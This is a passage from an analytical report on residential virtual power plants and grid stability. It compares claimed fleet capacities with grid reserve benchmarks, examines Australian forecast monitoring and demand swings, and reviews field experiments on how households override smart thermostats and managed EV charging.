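Frader-Thompson attributed perhaps 20% of the megawatts to commercial and industrial sites. The remaining 2.8 GW is about 1.1 kW per device, and most of the devices are thermostats. That is well below the 3 kW per air conditioner in the simulation by Almassalkhi and colleagues, so the total looks more like enrolled capacity than nameplate capacity.

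In June 2026, Sunrun and Tesla, which operate home batteries, joined with Renew Home, which manages smart thermostats. Sunrun (2026) announced that the three would together offer utilities and data-centre companies a far larger total, more than 16 GW. A footnote shows that this total adds two different measures, the rated capacity of the batteries and the heating and cooling demand that the companies could shift in one peak hour.

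The announcement doesn't divide the 16 GW between the two. Renew Home, since renamed Everyday Electric, claimed a little over 6 GW of its own in October (Everyday Electric, 2026). If that is roughly its share, its 8 million thermostats and other devices contribute about 0.75 kW each, and the batteries contribute about 10 GW in total. Sunrun refers to hundreds of thousands of battery systems, so each would need a rating above 10 kW on average. They could deliver that much only if they were charged and their owners weren't saving the energy for a power cut, which is one reason people buy them.

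Much less capacity is available in any one place. The companies say just over 300 MW is ready for use in Virginia, about 2% of the national total, and expect at least 500 MW there by 2030. They have also offered over 1 GW to PJM, the eastern wholesale market. The mainland United States has three main grids, each with its own frequency, so a national total overstates the capacity that could affect any one of them.

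The 16 GW also have no common controller yet. The agreement is a framework between separate companies, and Sunrun lists integrating their operations among the risks, along with getting customers' permission and dispatching accurately. But acquisitions are putting more devices under the control of fewer companies. EnergyHub's purchase enlarged its fleet by about a third, and in October 2026 Everyday Electric announced that it had bought Smartcar, a platform that connects cars to energy companies without extra hardware.

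### Kraken and the British total

Kraken, the software platform that grew out of the British supplier Octopus Energy, reported in March 2025 that it had more than 1.7 GW of "controllable load" from over 270,000 devices in homes (Kraken, 2025). The 1.7 GW is probably nameplate capacity, because most of the devices were electric cars and their chargers, and the average of 6.3 kW per device is close to the rating of a home charger.

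By July the total had reached 2 GW from over 500,000 devices, according to Kraken (2025). The 230,000 new devices added only about 0.3 GW, or 1.3 kW each. Either many of them were smaller, such as thermostats, or the company had changed how it counted.

Kraken's *No coal for Christmas!* (2025) announced a total of 5.7 GW that December and compared it to Europe's largest coal plant. Homes accounted for 2.5 GW, and the other 3.2 GW came from grid-scale batteries and power stations, which operators dispatch in the ordinary way. Kraken's customers also include Origin in Australia and Tokyo Gas in Japan, so some of the 2.5 GW may be outside Britain.

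Companies' claims to have the largest virtual power plant are a poor guide to size. *1KOMMA5° connects 500 MW to Europe’s largest virtual power plant*, a Hamburg company's release in pv magazine, makes that claim for about 50,000 home systems in Germany, Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands. Kraken's home fleet is several times as large on paper, so the companies evidently don't agree on what counts as a residential virtual power plant.

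Official figures are not marketing claims, but they are older. In a June 2026 consultation, the UK government put consumer-led flexibility in Great Britain at 2.5 GW in 2023 and said it aimed for 10 to 12 GW by 2030. The 2023 figure matches Kraken's 2.5 GW only by coincidence. It covers businesses as well as households, and the government's definition is broad enough to include people who shift their electricity use by hand.

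In 2023, about 72% of this flexibility would have had to act at once to match the 1.8 GW that Britain lost in March 2025. If it grows to the 10 to 12 GW aimed for, 15 to 18% would be enough.

The government also estimates that 11 organisations will control 300 MW or more in the first year of its new security rules, with a low case of 8 and a high case of 22. The estimates come from internal market analysis from 2023, and fleets have grown a great deal since. Public car chargers and grid-scale batteries count towards the threshold, as well as devices in homes.

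The 300 MW threshold uses nameplate capacity, so a firm could reach it with about 48,000 devices of the average size that Kraken reported in March 2025. Eleven firms at the threshold would hold 3.3 GW, more than the 2.5 GW of flexibility estimated for 2023. Both figures can be right because the first adds up device ratings and the second estimates flexibility. A fall in the number of firms wouldn't mean that less power was under automatic control, since two 300 MW fleets could merge into one of 600 MW.

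### Control that no fleet count includes

Some companies can control devices without running a virtual power plant. A solar inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. Many inverters connect to the internet, and a manufacturer with remote access may be able to change their settings or switch them off.

According to pv Europe, twelve manufacturers, nine of them based in China, had 85% of the global inverter market in 2023, and Chinese suppliers provided 70% of the inverters installed in Europe that year. In a question to the European Commission, *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid*, Groothuis (2025) attributed over 115 GW in Europe to Huawei and over 219 GW to six Chinese vendors together. These figures come from a member of the European Parliament who is arguing for restrictions, not from an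 official count.

They are also nameplate figures, and a remote command can remove only the power that the panels are producing at the time. Panels produce nothing at night, and some inverters are offline. Even so, continental Europe's containment reserves of 3,157 MW equal less than 3% of the capacity that Groothuis attributes to Huawei. If that estimate were ten times too high, the actual capacity of 11.5 GW could still supply more than three times those reserves on a sunny afternoon with most inverters online.

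The solar industry's own trade body, SolarPower Europe, commissioned a risk assessment from the engineering consultancy DNV. The resulting report, *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (Davidson, Müller-Mienack and colleagues, 2025), recommends minimum security requirements for the whole industry, with separate measures for systems already on roofs. SolarPower Europe's *New report* also calls for limits on remote control of European solar systems from outside the EU. Lithuania has restricted remote control of inverters since May 2025, and according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), the rules have applied to existing installations since May 2026.

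Inverter access only partly supports the idea that authority over the grid grows by aggregation. A few companies may be able to act as a common controller for far more capacity than any aggregator claims. But that power comes from a connection that manufacturers normally use for maintenance, not from millions of automatic decisions adding up. It would become control of the grid only if a manufacturer or an intruder used it that way.

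Thermostat defaults fit the claim better, because a manufacturer can turn thermostats it has already sold into a fleet. Google's Nest programme shows the older approach of asking customers first. Google (2024) describes a Michigan customer whose energy company wrote to ask whether she wanted to take part, after which it could adjust her thermostat at peak times.

The thermostat maker ecobee enrols eligible thermostats automatically and lets customers opt out. In May, 9to5Mac (2024) reported an update for customers who weren't in a utility programme. During a grid emergency, they would receive an alert, and then their thermostats would adjust automatically unless they opted out. The company now sells this to the power industry as a service. ecobee's *Grid Resiliency* says that traditional programmes reach the 20% of customers who sign up, while ecobee can enrol eligible devices among the other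 80% with no manual sign-up. The devices must already use eco+, the company's energy-saving software, and customers receive an email and a notice in the app.

Enrolling devices already installed in homes can enlarge a fleet very quickly. In Texas, ecobee enrolled 40,000 eligible devices this way in ERCOT's emergency programme through a partner, and reports that its available capacity there grew 48-fold after the launch. The response has been modest so far. ecobee (2026) published results from an independent evaluation of 11 events in 2025, covering more than 143,000 devices in Texas, California and the central United States. The average cut was 0.65 kW per device, and 73% of homes took part. The total was 108 MW across all three regions, and the largest figure that ecobee gives for a single event is 78.1 MW, in Texas.

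The same evaluation estimates that ecobee could control 2.8 GW across the United States and Canada by enrolling more thermostats. At the average cut the evaluators measured, that would take about 4.3 million thermostats, some thirty times as many as ecobee enrolled in 2025.

Phones can also delay charging by default, but each draws little power. At an assumed 10 watts each, 100 million phones would have to charge at the same time to draw 1 GW.

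### The counts against the largest credible loss

The table compares the fleets with a benchmark from the relevant grid: the 1.8 GW that Britain lost in March 2025, continental Europe's containment reserves, or Texas's proposed 3,200 MW threshold for a sudden loss of demand. The Texas comparison shows only the scale of the American fleets, because most of their devices are outside Texas.

| Fleet, date and source | Nameplate capacity | Enrolled capacity | Coincident response | Size against the benchmark |
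|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyHub, January 2026, from Roberts | No figure | About 3,500 MW, probably | No figure | 1.1 times the Texas threshold |
| Sunrun, Tesla and Renew Home, June 2026, from Sunrun | Part of a mixed total above 16,000 MW | The rest of that total | No figure | 5 times the Texas threshold |
| Homes on Kraken, December 2025, from Kraken | 2,500 MW, probably | No figure | No figure | 1.4 times the British loss, if all in Britain |
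| ecobee's emergency service, summer 2025, from ecobee | No figure | 108 MW in three regions | 78.1 MW in one Texas event | 2.4% of the Texas threshold |
| British consumer flexibility, 2023, from the UK government | No figure | 2,500 MW, some of it not automatic | No figure | 1.4 times the British loss |
| Huawei inverters in Europe, May 2025, from Groothuis | Over 115,000 MW | None | No figure | 36 times the European reserves |

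Only the smallest fleet has a figure for how much its devices respond at the same time. At 0.65 kW each, about 4.9 million thermostats on the Texas grid would have to respond together to reach the threshold there. On this evidence, the claim about size is plausible on paper in Britain and continental Europe, where total nameplate capacity is not low enough to refute it. But it remains unproven that enough power moves at the same time.

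Adding the rows together could count some devices more than once. Kraken usually reaches a car or charger through the manufacturer's cloud service, so both companies can command the same device and both may count it. EnergyHub's programmes may also include thermostats or batteries that appear in another company's total.

Nameplate capacity can also understate how much a battery can change the balance of the grid. A battery that switches from charging at 5 kW to discharging at 5 kW changes the balance by 10 kW. A fleet with 500 MW of nameplate capacity could therefore change it by 1,000 MW if the fleet was charging at full power just before the signal.

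### What the software decides

At EnergyHub, a person usually decides when the grid needs help. Roberts explains that most virtual power plants in the United States still work as demand response, which means the grid operator calls on them in an emergency, not every day. Utilities also decide which devices to recruit. Most programmes include only one kind of device, because regulators tend to fund utilities that way.

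Once the utility calls on the fleet, software works out what each device should do. Frader-Thompson says EnergyHub uses machine learning both to forecast the fleet's behaviour and to control it. For a thermostat, the software can estimate how quickly the home heats up in hot or humid weather and choose settings to suit. For a battery, it needs the state of charge and the usual operating mode. The company's car-charging demonstration also used an optimiser. So machine learning mostly predicts what the devices will do, and a person decides whether to use them.

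Kraken leaves fewer decisions to people. When a driver plugs in, the software delays charging until the cheapest and greenest hours of that night. It does this on ordinary nights as well as in emergencies, and nobody approves the schedule for each car. The software also pools home devices and offers them in the Balancing Mechanism, the market in which NESO buys last-minute changes in supply and demand. NESO decides whether to accept the offer.

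The company markets Kraken as an AI-powered operating system, but its engineers' account of car charging describes an optimiser that chooses hours by price and carbon emissions. The forecasts it uses may come from learned models, but nothing in that account requires them, and a simple program with tomorrow's prices could do much the same job. The difference may not matter much for the grid, since a hundred thousand chargers following the same simple rule can start together just as easily as a hundred thousand controlled by a learned model.

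With ecobee's emergency service, people make the main decision in advance, when the company and its partners agree on what will trigger an event and how far the thermostats may move. When a trigger occurs, customers receive an alert and their thermostats adjust automatically unless they opt out. Demand Side Analytics' *eco+ Thermostat Optimization Pilot* (2020) reports that the underlying software, eco+, tailors an algorithm to each customer's stated balance between comfort and savings and to the way the home gains and loses heat. This comes close to a learned model for each home, but it operates within an event that a rule has started.

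Frader-Thompson argues that large fleets are highly predictable because the random variation in each device's behavior averages out. But an error in the shared software affects every home at once. If one model overestimates every home's response to an unusual heatwave by 10%, adding more homes won't cancel the mistake, and a fleet that promised 3.5 GW would fall more than 300 MW short.

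## What system operators have observed

If every home in a fleet shared the same error, operators in the control room would see demand that differs from the forecast. Eastern Australia is a good place to look for such differences because households there are adding devices quickly. Australians installed 111,000 batteries between April and June 2026, a record for one quarter, according to the Clean Energy Regulator's *Consumer energy resources* (2026). The wholesale market also sets a new price every five minutes, so software that follows the price can respond 288 times a day.

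Since a rule change in December 2024, the grid operator (AEMO) and the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) have had to report on unscheduled price-responsive resources, which can react to the wholesale price but don't bid into the market or take dispatch instructions from it. AER (2025) includes home batteries, electric cars, hot-water systems and pool pumps in this category, but also smelters, foundries and backup generators. A large reaction to the price could therefore come from one smelter rather than a hundred thousand homes.

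### How AEMO looks for the devices in its forecasts

AEMO (2025) measures forecast deviation, which is forecast demand minus actual demand, and averages it in two ways. If d is the deviation in one interval and N is the number of intervals, then

mean bias error = (sum of all d) / N

root mean square error = √((sum of all d²) / N)

A positive bias means AEMO usually expected too much demand. The root mean square error gives extra weight to large misses, and misses in opposite directions don't cancel out.

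Batteries can make a demand forecast much less accurate while leaving its mean bias at zero. Suppose AEMO forecasts 8,000 MW for each of four half-hours. Prices are low in two of them, so batteries charge and demand is 300 MW above the forecast. Prices are high in the other two, so batteries discharge and demand is 300 MW below it. The mean bias is zero, but the root mean square error is 300 MW.

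Sorting the same half-hours by price would reveal the batteries' effect, because AEMO would have forecast too little demand when power was cheap and too much when it was expensive. AEMO plans to compare deviations with price where the data allow. It expects these devices to lower demand when prices are high and raise it when prices are very low or negative.

AEMO calculates its statistics for each region, across all half-hours in the quarter and separately for the evening peak, the middle of the day and the night. It does this for the forecast used in five-minute dispatch and for those made one hour ahead, four hours ahead and at 12:30 the day before. The lead time matters for judging whether the operator can contain a fleet. If AEMO misses a reaction the day before but forecasts it an hour ahead, many generators still have time to adjust. If the five-minute forecast misses it, the reserves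 that correct frequency have to cover the error.

AEMO will also check whether payments for those reserves rise along with the deviations. This could be the most useful figure for the opposing view, because an operator might contain price-responsive devices every day for years at a steadily rising cost that wouldn't appear in a list of blackouts.

### Why the cause of a deviation is hard to isolate

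Rooftop solar is the main obstacle to detecting when home batteries charge at the same time. When a cloud covers a suburb, its panels produce less and its homes draw more from the grid, much as they would if their batteries had all started charging.

AEMO tries to separate electricity use from rooftop solar output by calculating underlying demand, which is the demand the grid has to serve plus estimated rooftop output. It estimates that output by measuring relatively few solar systems and scaling up. As of December 2025, the estimates existed only for half-hour intervals, so AEMO couldn't make this correction to its five-minute forecasts. It makes no such correction for batteries or car charging at any interval.

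A half-hourly figure also smooths out short swings. If 600 MW of charging runs for five minutes, the half-hour average rises by only 100 MW.

AEMO warns that a correlation between price and forecast error doesn't establish a cause. Prices are often low in the middle of the day because solar output is high, and those are also the hours when a passing cloud can upset the forecast most. Errors could therefore cluster at low prices even if no device responded to prices.

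AEMO's register of small devices records what people have installed, but not whether their contracts expose the devices to a changing price. A battery that follows the wholesale price looks the same in the register as an identical one that only stores its owner's solar power. An annual survey asks market participants how many customers they have on each kind of tariff, but doesn't require them to estimate the megawatts for every category.

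### What the two annual reports are meant to add

AEMO publishes the results on its page *Unscheduled price responsive resources monitoring and reporting*. The dashboard there shows forecast accuracy and device uptake, and AEMO updates it after each quarter. Neither series isolates the effect of price-responsive devices, since forecast accuracy reflects errors from every cause. AEMO discusses the correlations in an annual report, due by 30 September.

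The AER scheduled the first of its own reports for 2026, due by 31 December. In its 2025 explanatory statement, it said it knew the size of the forecast deviations but not how much of them these devices caused. It plans to estimate the devices' share, possibly as a range, and then work out what the market price would have been if AEMO had foreseen their behaviour.

Suppose AEMO forecasts demand of 8,000 MW, but home batteries discharge unexpectedly and actual demand is 7,800 MW. Generators offer the first 7,800 MW at up to $120 per megawatt-hour and the last 200 MW at $300. Because the market buys enough to meet the forecast, the price is $300 instead of the $120 it would have been with a perfect forecast. Over five minutes, 7,800 MW supplies 650 megawatt-hours, so the forecast error costs buyers an extra $117,000.

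If the batteries caused only 50 MW of the deviation and mild weather the rest, a forecast that allowed for the batteries would have been 7,950 MW. The market would still have needed the $300 offer, so the estimated cost of the batteries' behaviour would be zero. Because generators' offers rise in steps, moderate uncertainty about the batteries' share of the deviation can lead to very large uncertainty about the cost.

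The AER expects the extra costs and emissions from generators running less efficiently to be immaterial because the market spreads balancing across many generators. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but the AER made it before producing its first estimate. Two Queensland network companies, Energex and Ergon Energy Network, have already objected that a separate report might imply that the devices don't matter to the performance of the wholesale market.

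The annual reports cover the previous financial year, which in Australia ends on 30 June. The period covered by the first AER report will therefore end one day before the start of a national offer that has created an incentive to switch on many devices at the same time.

### A jump in demand at 11 o'clock

On 1 July 2026, the Australian government launched the Solar Sharer Offer, which gives households three hours of free electricity a day. According to PV Tech's *Australia launches Solar Sharer Offer* (2026), larger retailers in New South Wales, South Australia and South East Queensland must offer it, and households choose whether to join. The free hours run from 11:00 to 14:00 in New South Wales and South East Queensland and from 12:00 to 15:00 in South Australia. Each home can use up to 24 kilowatt-hours free.

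By October, AEMO's chief executive, Daniel Westerman, was saying that the offer of free power was already causing a major leap in demand at 11 a.m. each day (Parkinson, 2026, *AEMO says batteries, big and small, cutting power prices*). *Stunning example of market working* (Vorrath, 2026) cites a chart that supports this and describes people using the free power for electric cars, batteries and appliances.

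The jump is good evidence that a common signal is coordinating many homes. It happens every day at the hour when the price changes, and the head of the system operator has pointed it out.

The jump in demand at 11:00 is weaker evidence of algorithmic control, because batteries on timers and people turning on washing machines respond to the same offer, and both raise demand. To learn how much of the jump is automatic, AEMO would have to separate batteries and car chargers from appliances that people start by hand.

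The 24-kilowatt-hour limit restrains total energy use more than the jump in demand at 11:00. A home that spreads its full allowance evenly over the three hours draws 8 kW, so 100,000 such homes would draw 800 MW. But a home could draw more than 8 kW at 11:00 and finish early. Demand should also rise more sharply at the start of the free period than it falls at the end, because every home can start at the same minute, while batteries stop charging whenever they are full.

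AEMO can learn to expect a jump this regular. It retrains its forecasting models continually and notes that they may capture the effect of price-responsive devices indirectly, through variables such as the time of day. Once a model's forecast includes 500 MW of extra demand at 11:00, the jump will add little to the forecast error even though demand still rises by the full 500 MW. Low forecast errors would therefore support the opposing view by showing that AEMO can anticipate the devices, but the devices' combined response could still be large.

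The timing also helps limit the risk from a sudden jump in demand. AEMO treats 11:00 to 13:00 as the typical period of lowest daytime demand, and rooftop panels often produce more then than the grid can easily use. The government wanted the offer to raise demand in these hours, so a jump in the middle of a sunny day does much of what was intended, though the same jump on a winter evening would be a serious problem.

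Daylight saving provides a check on whether the offer is causing the jump. If retailers apply the free hours by local time, the jump in New South Wales should have moved an hour earlier relative to the sun when the clocks changed on 4 October. Queensland doesn't change its clocks, so its jump should have stayed at the same time. Ordinary changes in sunshine would not produce that difference between the states.

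### Swings that nobody has explained

Other swings in demand happen at unannounced times. WattClarity, an independent website that analyses the Australian electricity market, has been collecting examples under the title *A pattern is emerging*. They include a drop of 622 MW in New South Wales in one five-minute interval on 7 October 2026, and repeated rises and falls in Victoria on 13 July and 15 September. In the July entry, WattClarity asks whether the cause is home devices that the operator can't see and that are exposed to the wholesale price.

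Responses to price can produce growing swings in the model by Roozbehani and colleagues, so the idea is plausible. WattClarity describes "increasing oscillations" in Victoria in July, which would fit that pattern if the phrase means that the swings were growing.

But the title of the collection also raises the possibility of poorly tuned forecasts. A forecasting program that overcorrects for its last error could make the market's demand figure swing up and down even if no home devices were involved. Cloud could also cause swings, but it would be unlikely to make demand reverse every five minutes, each time in the opposite direction to the latest price change. The order of price and demand changes is therefore more informative than the size of any one swing.

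If home batteries charging at 5 kW each caused the 622 MW drop on 7 October, about 124,000 of them would have had to stop within five minutes, or half as many if they switched directly from charging to discharging at the same power. This is conceivable, since 111,000 batteries were installed in Australian homes in one quarter, but it would require a large group on price-following contracts in a single state.

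The Solar Sharer Offer probably didn't trigger that drop. The market runs on standard time all year, so its 12:40 interval was 13:40 on Sydney clocks, 20 minutes before the free period ended. Some batteries would have been full by then, but batteries with different sizes and starting charges shouldn't all fill up in the same five minutes.

In an earlier case, an investigator who looked only at the demand figure might have blamed batteries for a jump that cloud may well have caused. WattClarity's *A +460MW jump in NSW demand* (2025) describes a 460 MW rise in demand in New South Wales between 13:05 and 13:10 on 20 December 2025. Output from the state's large solar farms fell over the same five minutes. Cloud that reached the farms may well have reached rooftops too, and homes whose panels suddenly produced less would have drawn more from the grid.

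The regulator has reached a firmer conclusion about similar events. AER's *Electricity prices above $5,000 MWh* (2026) examined three half-hours, on 25 and 26 November and 19 December 2025, when the price in New South Wales exceeded $5,000 per megawatt-hour. No forecast had predicted these prices. Each time, a sharp fall in rooftop solar output caused a sudden increase in demand. Some generators couldn't start or raise their output quickly enough, and network limits made the shortage worse.

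Small devices moved the whole market in those half-hours without a common controller or price signal. No one had ordered a cut in the panels' output. The effect came from millions of separate purchases and the weather, so calling it authority over the grid would be misleading. It also gives a baseline for judging batteries, since a grid with no price-following software would still have sudden swings like these.

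### Batteries during a heatwave

The clearest measurement of home batteries comes from an evening when most of them were probably helping the grid. At 6 p.m. on 27 January 2026, demand in Victoria broke a 17-year-old record by nearly 200 MW, according to a speech by Westerman reported in Renew Economy's *Big and small batteries fundamentally changing the grid* (2026). nemlog's *The Quiet Battery* gives the household side of his account, in which homes with batteries were drawing 1.4 kW less from the grid at the time of the record than homes with solar panels alone.

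Many of these batteries had no common controller. Westerman said they were in "passive mode", meaning they stored solar energy during the day and supplied their own homes in the evening. Some also charged when their retailer's price was lower, so a common signal may have influenced them. For the rest, the sun and the household's routine were enough to set when they charged and discharged.

At 1.4 kW per home, about 143,000 homes with batteries would reduce demand by 200 MW. The 111,000 batteries installed across Australia from April to June could therefore offset about 155 MW on a similar evening. Demand does fall across these homes at the same time, but by less than the batteries' nameplate capacity. If each battery were rated at 5 kW, for example, a 1.4 kW reduction would be only 28% of its rating.

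The comparison may not measure the batteries' effect exactly, because people who buy batteries may also have larger solar systems or use electricity differently from their neighbours. Comparing the same homes before and after installation, on evenings with similar weather, would give a better estimate.

Passive operation limits the risk as well as the benefit. A battery that only supplies its own home can't reduce that home's demand below zero, however high the wholesale price goes. But even without a software failure, a cloudy day across Victoria could leave most of the batteries low on the same evening, and they would reduce demand by less than AEMO had come to expect.

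The effect also occurs outside extreme heat. *Quarterly Energy Dynamics report* (Galloway, 2026) presents AEMO's finding that home batteries shifted demand from the evening peak to the daytime between April and June 2026. Forecasters can learn a shift that lasts a whole quarter more easily than a response on a few very hot days.

Fleets with a common controller have been smaller. Parkinson (2026), in *More than 7,000 home batteries orchestrated to help meet demand peak*, calls the coordination of those batteries during a heatwave the biggest virtual power plant deployment to date. The claim presumably refers to Australian home batteries, since ecobee's American programme covered far more thermostats.

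If each of the 7,000 batteries delivered 5 kW, the fleet would provide 35 MW. In passive mode, at Victoria's 1.4 kW per home, the same batteries might provide about 10 MW, so central control would add about 25 MW. By comparison, Australia's grid-scale batteries delivered an average of more than 1,000 MW during the evening peak in the first quarter of 2026, according to Renew Economy.

On this evidence, common controllers don't yet direct much of Australia's home battery response. Most of it seems to come from batteries that follow their own simple rules, and a growing share from batteries that follow tariffs. A licence for fleet operators would cover neither group. But the passive batteries are the easiest to defend as an ordinary part of demand, since each serves only the home that paid for it.

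### The limits of the operators' records

A household meter normally records how much grid power the whole home uses, so an operator can't tell from a lower reading whether a battery started supplying the kitchen or the owner switched off the oven. Companies that control batteries and chargers probably have logs of when each device changed its output. Comparing those logs with the timing of the Victorian swings could answer WattClarity's question much more directly than further study of total demand.

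Lists of striking events have a different weakness. Several of WattClarity's entries began with an automatic alert for a large change in demand, so they give little indication of how often the price moved sharply and demand did not change. Ten large swings after price changes would be persuasive if there had been twelve such price changes, but much less so if there had been a thousand. AEMO's statistics avoid this problem because they include every interval, although averaging can hide a brief event that an alert would catch.

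The monitoring also gives AEMO information but not control over the devices. AEMO's *Price Responsive Reporting* lists possible steps if forecasts deteriorate: seeking more data, improving the forecasting methods and, in extreme cases, calling for changes to the market's design. These steps could help the operator prepare for the devices' next response, but would not stop one already under way.

Australia's experience may not transfer well to other grids. The country has more than 4.3 million rooftop solar systems, so its most visible new jump in demand comes at midday, when power is plentiful. In a colder country where electric cars and heat pumps respond to a cheap night rate, an equally coordinated jump would come when there is no solar output.

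A record without large failures is also poor evidence of safety while fleets are new. If large failures happened at random, three times a year on average, about one year in twenty would still pass without any. At the 0.73 a year that NESO assumes for losses like Britain's in March 2025, nearly half of all years would pass without one. Earlier years without failures add less evidence than their number suggests, because the fleet was much smaller than the one now in people's homes.

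## Experiments on whether households keep control

Field experiments follow individual homes, so they can show how often people stepped in to correct their own devices, which a grid's operating record can't. They also test a common defence of automatic control, that each household agreed to take part and can override the software at any time.

Assigning homes to treatments at random should make the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. Chance can still shift an estimate, and the standard error measures roughly how much. The true effect is usually within two standard errors of the estimate.

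### Thermostats and the people who adjust them

*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on 1,379 California homes in 2012 and 2013. A random half were offered a free smart thermostat, and installers fitted one in 73% of those homes. The thermostats changed electricity use by an estimated −0.001 kilowatt-hours (kWh) an hour, with a standard error of 0.022, compared with average use of 1.14 kWh an hour. The true effect could plausibly range from a 4% saving to a 4% increase.

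In 372 homes with logged data, nearly everyone programmed a schedule, and the typical settings matched official advice on saving energy. But people overrode their schedules 1.7 times a day on average, usually to make the house cooler in summer or warmer in winter, which may explain why the savings were so small.

This gives only limited support to the view that people keep automation in check, because these households were overriding their own schedules, not an outside firm's commands. Someone who turns up the heating after coming home early, for example, isn't resisting outside control.

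On 18 days when the utility asked customers to save power, homes with the new thermostats used about 4% less electricity. Hourly estimates suggest that these homes raised their use again before the peak period ended, though most of the estimates are too noisy to distinguish from zero. An operator relying on the full saving until 7 p.m. might lose part of it early.

*Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer test, because software changed the settings in response to electricity prices. The study covered 2,133 Ontario homes with ecobee thermostats, whose owners had already volunteered to share their data. In August 2019, ecobee encouraged 1,319 of these owners, chosen at random, to switch on eco+, which can raise a home's temperature setting by 1 to 4 °F between 11:00 and 17:00, when power is most expensive.

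About 80% of the encouraged homes enrolled, but only 367 completed the steps that activated the price response. Air conditioners in the encouraged group as a whole ran 1.73 fewer minutes per hour in the expensive period. Encouragement raised activation by about 24 percentage points, so dividing 1.73 by 0.24 gives a reduction of about 7 minutes per hour in homes that activated the feature because of the encouragement. In their full calculation, Blonz and colleagues estimate this reduction at 7.28 minutes (standard error 1.19), which is 88% of normal running time.

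Across the whole sample, including homes without the feature, households overrode their thermostats during the expensive period on about 5% of summer days. During an override, the reduction in running time shrank to 0.8 minutes an hour, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. The override probably works for households that use it, but few do on a given day.

Few people changed the feature permanently either. Its strength can be set from 1 to 5, with a default of 4. The following January, 72% of enrolled homes still had their initial setting, and only 7% had turned the feature off after setting it up. Blonz and colleagues interpret this as people tolerating the feature more than neglecting it, since they overrode it when uncomfortable and two-thirds of homes had no measurable increase in discomfort. That interpretation is reasonable, but it also means most households had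 little reason to notice what the software was doing.

### Car charging with a price or a controller

Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, compared giving drivers the same price signal with having one controller schedule their charging, using 202 electric cars in Alberta. They randomly assigned 62 cars to a control group that stayed on a flat rate. Drivers of another 70 earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kWh for charging at home from 10:00 to 14:00 or from 22:00 to 6:00. Drivers of the remaining 70 earned the same reward at any hour, but an app chose when their cars charged. These drivers could override the app by pressing "Charge Now", but they lost that day's reward if they did.

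To simulate a street full of electric cars, Bailey and colleagues assigned the cars in groups of ten to imaginary transformers. They gave each transformer a random capacity every day, added typical household demand, and recorded how far the total exceeded the capacity. In the managed group, the app staggered charging among the ten cars to keep the total within capacity where possible.

| Change in overload, kWh per hour (standard error) | Price group | Managed group |
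|---|---|---|
| During the cheap hours | +0.96 (0.28) | −0.15 (0.10) |
| At other times | −0.77 (0.17) | −0.72 (0.18) |

Both treatments cut overloads outside the cheap hours by about two-thirds. But the price more than doubled overloads in the cheap hours, because many cars started charging when the reward began at 22:00. Compared with the control group, the average maximum demand on a transformer was 24% higher with the price and 17% lower with the app.

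The drivers who created the new peak had complete control of their cars. They didn't know about the imaginary transformers and had no command to override. The app took over some of the drivers' decisions and produced a smaller peak. A household's control over its own device therefore doesn't guarantee any limit on the devices' combined effect.

This is direct evidence about streets but only indirect evidence about whole grids. Bailey and colleagues expect the varied habits of millions of customers to reduce the strain at larger scales. However, the jump in Australian demand at 11:00 suggests that a shared price can still coordinate homes across a region.

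Drivers in the managed group overrode only 44 of 5,743 charging sessions, or 0.8%. But 20 of the group's 70 cars dropped out, compared with 9 in the price group and 3 in the control group. Nine of the 20 were Teslas that lost their connection when Tesla's system blocked the app and their owners didn't reset their passwords. Excluding the password failures, the difference in dropouts between the managed and price groups is small enough to be due to chance, though some owners might have reset their passwords if they had valued the programme more.

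### Joining by choice and joining by default

The owners of all 202 cars in the Alberta trial had answered advertisements for it. Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026), in *If you build it, they may not come*, avoided this self-selection by randomly assigning offers to almost every customer household known to own an electric car at one California supplier, Peninsula Clean Energy. Their sample was 12,174 households without solar panels. Some were offered managed charging, with randomly varied monthly payments, and others were offered different tariffs or monitoring alone.

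With no monthly payment, 1.0% of households enrolled in managed charging. Just over 2% enrolled for $5 a month, just over 4% for $20, and 4.6% for $40 (about 15% of the average bill). Enrolment at $0 was about half the rate for monitoring alone, so reluctance to share data probably doesn't fully explain why so few households enrolled.

About 20% of those who enrolled never used managed charging but still collected their payments. Only five households actively left. The offers changed average electricity use by −0.004 kWh an hour (standard error 0.004), and Burlig and colleagues could rule out a fall of more than 1.4%.

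The two car experiments had different defaults. In Alberta, the app managed each charging session unless the driver intervened, and drivers almost never did. In California, enrolled drivers had to activate managed charging themselves, and a fifth never did. Nobody randomly assigned drivers to these defaults, and the samples were very different, but driver inaction would explain both results.

Tariffs show a similar contrast. Ontario has put households on time-varying prices by default since 2012. Anyone can opt out, but Blonz and colleagues report that more than 90% of households are on these prices. When Peninsula Clean Energy invited customers to choose a steeper version of their existing time-varying tariff, only 3 to 4% did. The two offers were different, but it is hard to explain such a wide gap by local preferences alone.

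Burlig and colleagues argue that managed charging has to be opt-in because owners must give the utility access to their cars, whereas a utility can put customers on a tariff by default. This is true of a utility that has no connection to the car, but a manufacturer already has one and could enrol cars automatically, as ecobee did with thermostats.

People who join by default don't necessarily leave sooner than people who choose to join. Bailey and colleagues later offered managed charging to their control group, and 34 of the 35 who responded accepted. Six months later, 28 of those 34 (82%) were still taking part. In the original managed group, which was enrolled by default, 50 of the 61 cars without password failures (also 82%) stayed until the trial ended. The numbers are small, but they suggest that researchers can't tell from a low departure rate whether people chose a programme or just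 never decided against it.

### What overrides do to the total

If 100,000 homes each offer 1 kW and 20% of them override the command, the other 80,000 still provide 80 MW. The 20% is illustrative, and the table repeats the calculation with measured override rates, still assuming 1 kW per home.

| Homes or sessions that don't follow the command | Share | Power that still moves |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 20% | 80 MW |
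| Managed charging sessions in Alberta, from Bailey and colleagues | 0.8% | 99 MW |
| Thermostats in Ontario on an average summer day, from Blonz and colleagues | 5% | 95 MW |
| Enrolled California drivers who never used managed charging, from Burlig and colleagues | 20% | 80 MW at most |
| Homes that didn't take part in ecobee's 2025 events | 27% | 73 MW |

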